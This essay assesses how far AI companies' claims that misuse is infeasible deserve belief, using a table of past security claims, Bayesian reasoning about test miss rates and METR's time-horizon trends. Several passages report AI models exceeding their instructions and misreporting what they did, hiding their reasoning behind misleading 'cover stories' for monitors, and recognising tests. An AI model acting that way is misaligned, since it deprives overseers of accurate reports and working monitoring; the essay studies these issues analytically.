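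OpenAI's decision to give up a new version of its flagship model shortly before its annual developer conference is good evidence that a self-assessment can stop a release even when stopping is expensive. But the tests checked whether the model behaved as users wanted, not whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a bank. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, since few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A decision to withhold a model because it would be useful to criminals would be stronger evidence, since that model might still be an excellent product for everyone else. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, companies usually add safeguards and release it anyway.

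Reports of OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra don't include the model's scores or the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how badly it failed or whether OpenAI would have released an earlier model with the same results.

eWeek reports that OpenAI also paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. When OpenAI overhauled its safety framework, it had not said when the run would resume.

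### What employees think

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described internal debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

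The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean almost any number. Their main concern was controlling the models, which is a different problem from misuse. Still, their criticism is more credible because they have information that outsiders lack and spoke despite a financial interest in their employers' success.

The employees' account doesn't contradict the evidence from GPT-6.1 Astra. If employees think a model is too dangerous to release and the company hasn't released it, the process has worked so far. The employees doubt whether it will keep working under commercial pressure. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

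Sources also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning completely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Apollo used written reasoning to check whether GPT-5.5 recognised a test, and that check would be much less reliable for a model that disguised its reasoning.

Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would keep the models away from outside criminals but would not address the risks of using them inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use for the same reason.

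## How much weight a laboratory's reassurance deserves

Most people who hear that a new model isn't dangerous can't test it themselves, so they have to decide how much to believe the company. They can start with the record of similar claims. The table lists 22 of them, with the barrier each relied on. A zero in the last column means the misuse was already feasible when the speaker made the claim.

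| Claim | Barrier | Verdict | Years until overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read a passport chip beyond 10 cm (State Department, 2005) | Distance | Wrong when made | 0 |
| People don't leave iris patterns at crime scenes (Daugman, 2006) | No trace left behind | Overtaken later | 16 at most |
| Irises are "virtually impossible to replicate" (Samsung, 2017) | Difficulty of copying | Wrong when made | 0 |
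| Iris templates "cannot be reconstructed" (BI2, by 2012) | Irreversible code | Wrong when made | 0 |
| Encrypted templates cannot be reconstructed (Iris ID, 2023) | Encryption | Held | Not yet |
| You "probably couldn't identify" your own ratings (Netflix, 2006) | Missing names | Wrong when made | 0 |
| Search accounts had no "personally-identifiable data" (AOL, 2006) | Missing names | Wrong when made | 0 |
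| "No patient information has been compromised" (Ley, 2016) | Missing names | Unresolved | Unknown |
| Tracing an anonymous writer takes too much work (users' assumption) | Labour | Overtaken later | No start date |
| Decoding the RSA message would take 40 quadrillion years (Rivest, 1977) | Computing power | Overtaken later | 17 |
| AES-128 is impractical to break | Computing power | Held | Not yet |
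| New cryptographic weaknesses pose no immediate threat (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) | Not stated | Unresolved | Unknown |
| Eavesdropping on GSM calls is "practically unlikely" (GSMA, 2009) | Skill and equipment | Overtaken later | 1 |
| Getting Windows NT passwords without an administrator's is "unsubstantiated" (Microsoft, 1997) | Special access | Overtaken later | 0.25 |
| This attack on a car needs physical access (Ford, 2013) | Special access | Held | Not yet |
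| Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours (Anthropic, 2025) | Safeguards | Held | Not yet |
| Safeguards stop misuse of a model that anyone can download | Safeguards | Wrong when made | 0 |
| GPT-4 gives at most mild help with biological threats (OpenAI, 2024) | Lack of useful help | Held | Not yet |
| Models add little to the internet for trained biologists' planning | Lack of useful help | Overtaken later | About 2 |
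| Models give hackers "only limited, incremental" help (OpenAI, 2024) | Lack of useful help | Overtaken later | About 2 |
| Mythos 5.1 can't replace scarce specialists (Anthropic, 2026) | Lack of useful help | Held, on thin evidence | Not yet |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't extend what open models can do (Moonshot, 2026) | Lack of useful help | Held | Not yet |

### Why the table gives no failure rate

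Of the 20 claims with a clear outcome, 13 (65%) eventually failed. That share is not an estimate of how often companies are wrong, because failures are more likely to be reported. A journalist can write about an iris scanner that accepted a photograph but has no story if nobody managed to fool it, and researchers prefer to publish attacks that worked.

A moderate bias of this kind could produce the whole result. Suppose, for illustration, that only one claim in ten fails, but people are 17 times as likely to write about a failure as about a claim that held. Published cases would then include 17 failures for every nine successes, and the failure rate would again appear to be 65%.

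The claims that held are an odd group too. Ford was describing one attack and Anthropic one test, so later events could not make either claim false. The claims about Mythos 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were at most about three months old in early December 2026. Some failures may also be missing altogether, because an insurer that matched medical bills to its customers wouldn't announce it.

Nobody has counted all the claims companies have made that misuse is infeasible, and for biometrics or databases it is probably too late to do so. For AI, someone could still list every misuse assessment in the reports that the leading companies published in 2026, before knowing how any of them turned out, and check them a few years later.

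### How much a clearance should change your mind

Even without a failure rate, a reader can work out how much weight a clearance deserves from how good the testing was. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. All the numbers in the next example are invented.

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous in some particular way, and that the company's tests correctly clear 95% of the safe models, or 760 of the 800. If the tests miss half of the dangerous models, they clear another 100. If all we know about a model is that it passed, the chance that it is dangerous is then 100 in 860, or about 12%, compared with 20% before testing. If the tests miss only one dangerous model in ten, 780 models pass and 20 of them are dangerous, or about 3%.

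In general, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

where *p* is the chance before testing, *m* is the miss rate (the share of dangerous models that pass) and *c* is the share of safe models that pass. The starting point matters as well. Someone who thinks a more capable model has a 50% chance of being dangerous should still put it at 34% after the weaker test, and at about 10% after the better one.

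Companies rarely publish a miss rate, but Active Site's laboratory trial came with a similar figure. The trial would have missed a doubling in novices' odds of success 64% of the time. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it doubles those odds, and the chance of this was 20% before the trial. A result of "no significant difference" should then lower the chance only to about 14%.

The quality of a company's test often matters more than the company's sincerity. Suppose the company hides one bad result in ten and clears the model anyway. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises from about 12% to 13% with the weaker test, and from about 3% to 5% with the better one. An honest company with a weak test therefore deserves less confidence than a slightly dishonest company with a good one. In Australia, researchers could trace some of the patients in 30 years of medical bills published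 by the health department, even though the regulator accepted that the department had acted in good faith.

A company's honesty matters more as tests improve, because better tests produce more bad results that it could hide. If a company cleared every model regardless of the results, the chance would stay at 20%.

### Why a reassurance needs an expiry date

A claim about what AI models can do also gets less reliable as newer models arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, found that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In a year that comes to

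2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

so the best models at the end of the year can do tasks about ten times as long as the best models at the start.

If a dangerous project is *k* times as long as the longest task current models can manage, it stays out of reach for about 3.6 × log₂(*k*) months. That is less than four months for a project twice as long and about a year for one ten times as long. This assumes that the length of task models can manage keeps doubling about every 3.6 months and that length is the only obstacle.

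The speed of the trend is better established than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but growth is so fast that even an error that large would move an expiry date by only about four months. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

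Forecasts of the trend go out of date quickly too. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours (with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66), and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called the prediction much too conservative. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Results on the two sets aren't directly comparable, but the January forecast now looks better than it did in March.

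A claim about one named model stays accurate longer than a claim about "our models". GPT-4, for example, did not get better at virology when its successors came out. But people can give an old model new tools, train it further or find a new jailbreak, so a claim about a single model should also expire eventually. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an assumption fails. A company could do the same with its own reassurances, for example by withdrawing them after six months or whenever somebody publishes a relevant jailbreak.

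### Longer tasks and misuse

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete does not mean that misuse will increase tenfold or that the model is ten times as useful to an attacker. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks behind its established measurements come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. METR found that models did worse on messier work.

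The horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker cares about one particular task, and the average doesn't show which third that task falls into.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's tests with what OpenAI and Google had disclosed about research work inside the companies. The projection for September 2026 was that the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from a different index, not a METR measurement. Naam also lists critics'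 objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. But even if the comparison exaggerates the gap tenfold, real work would still be much harder for the models than the projection implies.

METR's update included some work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Epoch AI had likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models intensively.

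METR's trend in task length is probably a better guide to hacking than to other misuse, because the result of a break-in, like that of METR's tasks, is easy to check. It is a poor guide to biological weapons, because laboratory work is slow and failures are hard to diagnose. It also doesn't measure how many people want to cause harm.

### OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2

Laboratories have also overestimated the danger of a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write realistic paragraphs, but withheld the full version. Synced (2019) attributes the decision to fears of misuse such as generating fake news. OpenAI released larger versions in stages over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits. In August,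 when a half-size version was already public, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of it could still change the plan to release the full one.

No such use came to light, and OpenAI released the full model in November. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. These findings were a weak test of the original warning, because the public had only had access to the smaller versions until then. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably.

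Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the gradual release as a precedent, arguing that researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work and that somebody had to create them.

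People did misuse OpenAI's later models, though often in ways the company had not emphasised. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it had first prepared for dangers such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from its programming model, Codex. The actual cases included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. By 2026 there was better evidence of organised crime. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a "pig butchering" scam, in which criminals win a victim's trust before taking their money. The scammers looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine, replied to their social media posts about golf, and used ChatGPT to make the messages more engaging and less obviously foreign.

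On the evidence OpenAI published, the warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm. The broader warning that people would misuse text generators came true, but with better models. A warning therefore needs the same details as a reassurance, including which model it covers, what the misuse would be and when it might happen. Otherwise its supporters can cite any later scam as proof.

Alarms become less informative when a company raises them easily. If, again using the invented 1,000 models, the company catches nine in ten of the dangerous ones but also flags half of the safe ones as a precaution, it flags 180 dangerous models and 400 safe ones, so only 31% of its alarms are correct. Such caution may still be right, but outsiders shouldn't treat each alarm as a finding that the model is dangerous.

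### Who has predicted progress well

Whether to believe companies or their doubters depends partly on who has understood the technology better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic about progress, but their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if given six to 18 months to come true. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it most.

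| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | A three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
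| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd chose which forecasts to score, including some of his own, which he rates as better than most but too slow. Nearly all the forecasts he scored concern things that are easy to count. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now.

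Parry and colleagues found the opposite mistake in forecasts of Active Site's trial, where most people greatly overestimated how much models would help novices. Superforecasters did best this time, making up 10 of the 15 most accurate forecasters. They seem to expect less change than other people do, which helped them predict how novices would do in a laboratory but hurt their forecasts about mathematics.

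An outside expert who says a model isn't capable of much is therefore not a safe substitute for the company's own view. But company leaders' good record of predicting progress doesn't show that their reassurances are reliable. A chief executive who is raising money benefits from predicting that models will soon be very capable and gains much less from predicting that they will be dangerous, so even a well-informed one may be candid only about capabilities.

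### Trusting, discounting or checking

The best argument for trusting the laboratories is that they know the most about their models. They can test them months before anyone else, remove the safeguards, and read the records of how customers use them. A critic who spends a weekend testing a model through a public account may well underestimate what it can do. Laboratories also sometimes act against their commercial interest, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

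But a developer can know its product well without knowing what an attacker has. Netflix knew its data better than anyone but didn't allow for what people had posted on IMDb. The companies' knowledge may also be less firm than it looks from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential evidence to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to combine it. The assessment wasn't about misuse, but judging whether a model would help an attacker is hardly simpler.

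Others would discount whatever a laboratory says because it profits from being believed. The company usually chooses the threshold, the tests and the wording, so it can mislead people without saying anything false. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. In METR's assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is plausible, but readers can't check whether it explains every redaction.

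Discounting all of a developer's claims equally has its own problems. Anthropic profits when people believe its models are safe, but also when they believe the models are powerful enough to need special protection, so it isn't obvious which way to correct for its incentives. Equal discounting also doesn't help readers tell a company's sound claims from its unsound ones. It makes more sense to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as admitting that a model has crossed a threshold.

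The remaining option is to judge each claim by its stated conditions, by outside tests and by its date. This avoids guessing anyone's motives, and it explains the outcomes in the table better than the speaker's identity does. Ford's statement held because it covered one attack, while Samsung's failed because it covered every way of imitating an eye. Outside tests can add a lot if their weaknesses differ from those of the company's tests. On the invented numbers above, if two tests each miss half of the dangerous models for unrelated reasons, a model that passes both has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. If the outsiders reuse the company's questions and miss the same models, the chance stays at 12%.

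Checking a developer's claims takes work and often requires information that the company keeps secret. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, but readers still have to take METR's word for how it weighed that evidence. This is better than taking the company's word, because METR has less at stake.

When a company gives the conditions under which its claim holds, an outside test or a date, the best approach is to check those details. If it gives none of these, its reassurance is weak evidence, and a reader should keep roughly their earlier estimate of how feasible misuse is. They can do so without assuming that the company is lying.

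### Where older technologies are a poor guide

An AI company may be wrong about its own product in ways that a phone maker would not be, because developers train a model and then have to find out what it can do. OpenAI did not design GPT-4's knowledge of virology in the way that Samsung's engineers designed the Galaxy S8's scanner, whose measurements they could have listed. GPT-5.5 also sometimes seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which a passport chip could not do.

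The older claims also tended to concern one misuse at a time. An AI model can help with thousands of tasks, and each needs its own threat model and tests, so the claim that a model is safe is much broader.

AI companies can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, so a mistaken claim about such a model may do less damage than the older cases suggest. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers within days of learning about a way past its safeguards, whereas AOL could not retrieve the search records that people had already copied. Open-weight models, like AOL's records, can't be recalled once people have copied them.

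Most of the older mistakes were also survivable. Phone makers could learn from scanners that people had fooled, and cryptographers learned which ciphers to trust partly by watching others fail. Learning about biological weapons that way would be too dangerous. Equally good testing could leave a 3% chance that a phone's scanner is easy to fool and a 3% chance that a model would help someone start an epidemic. The phone's owner may accept the first risk, but the second is far too high.
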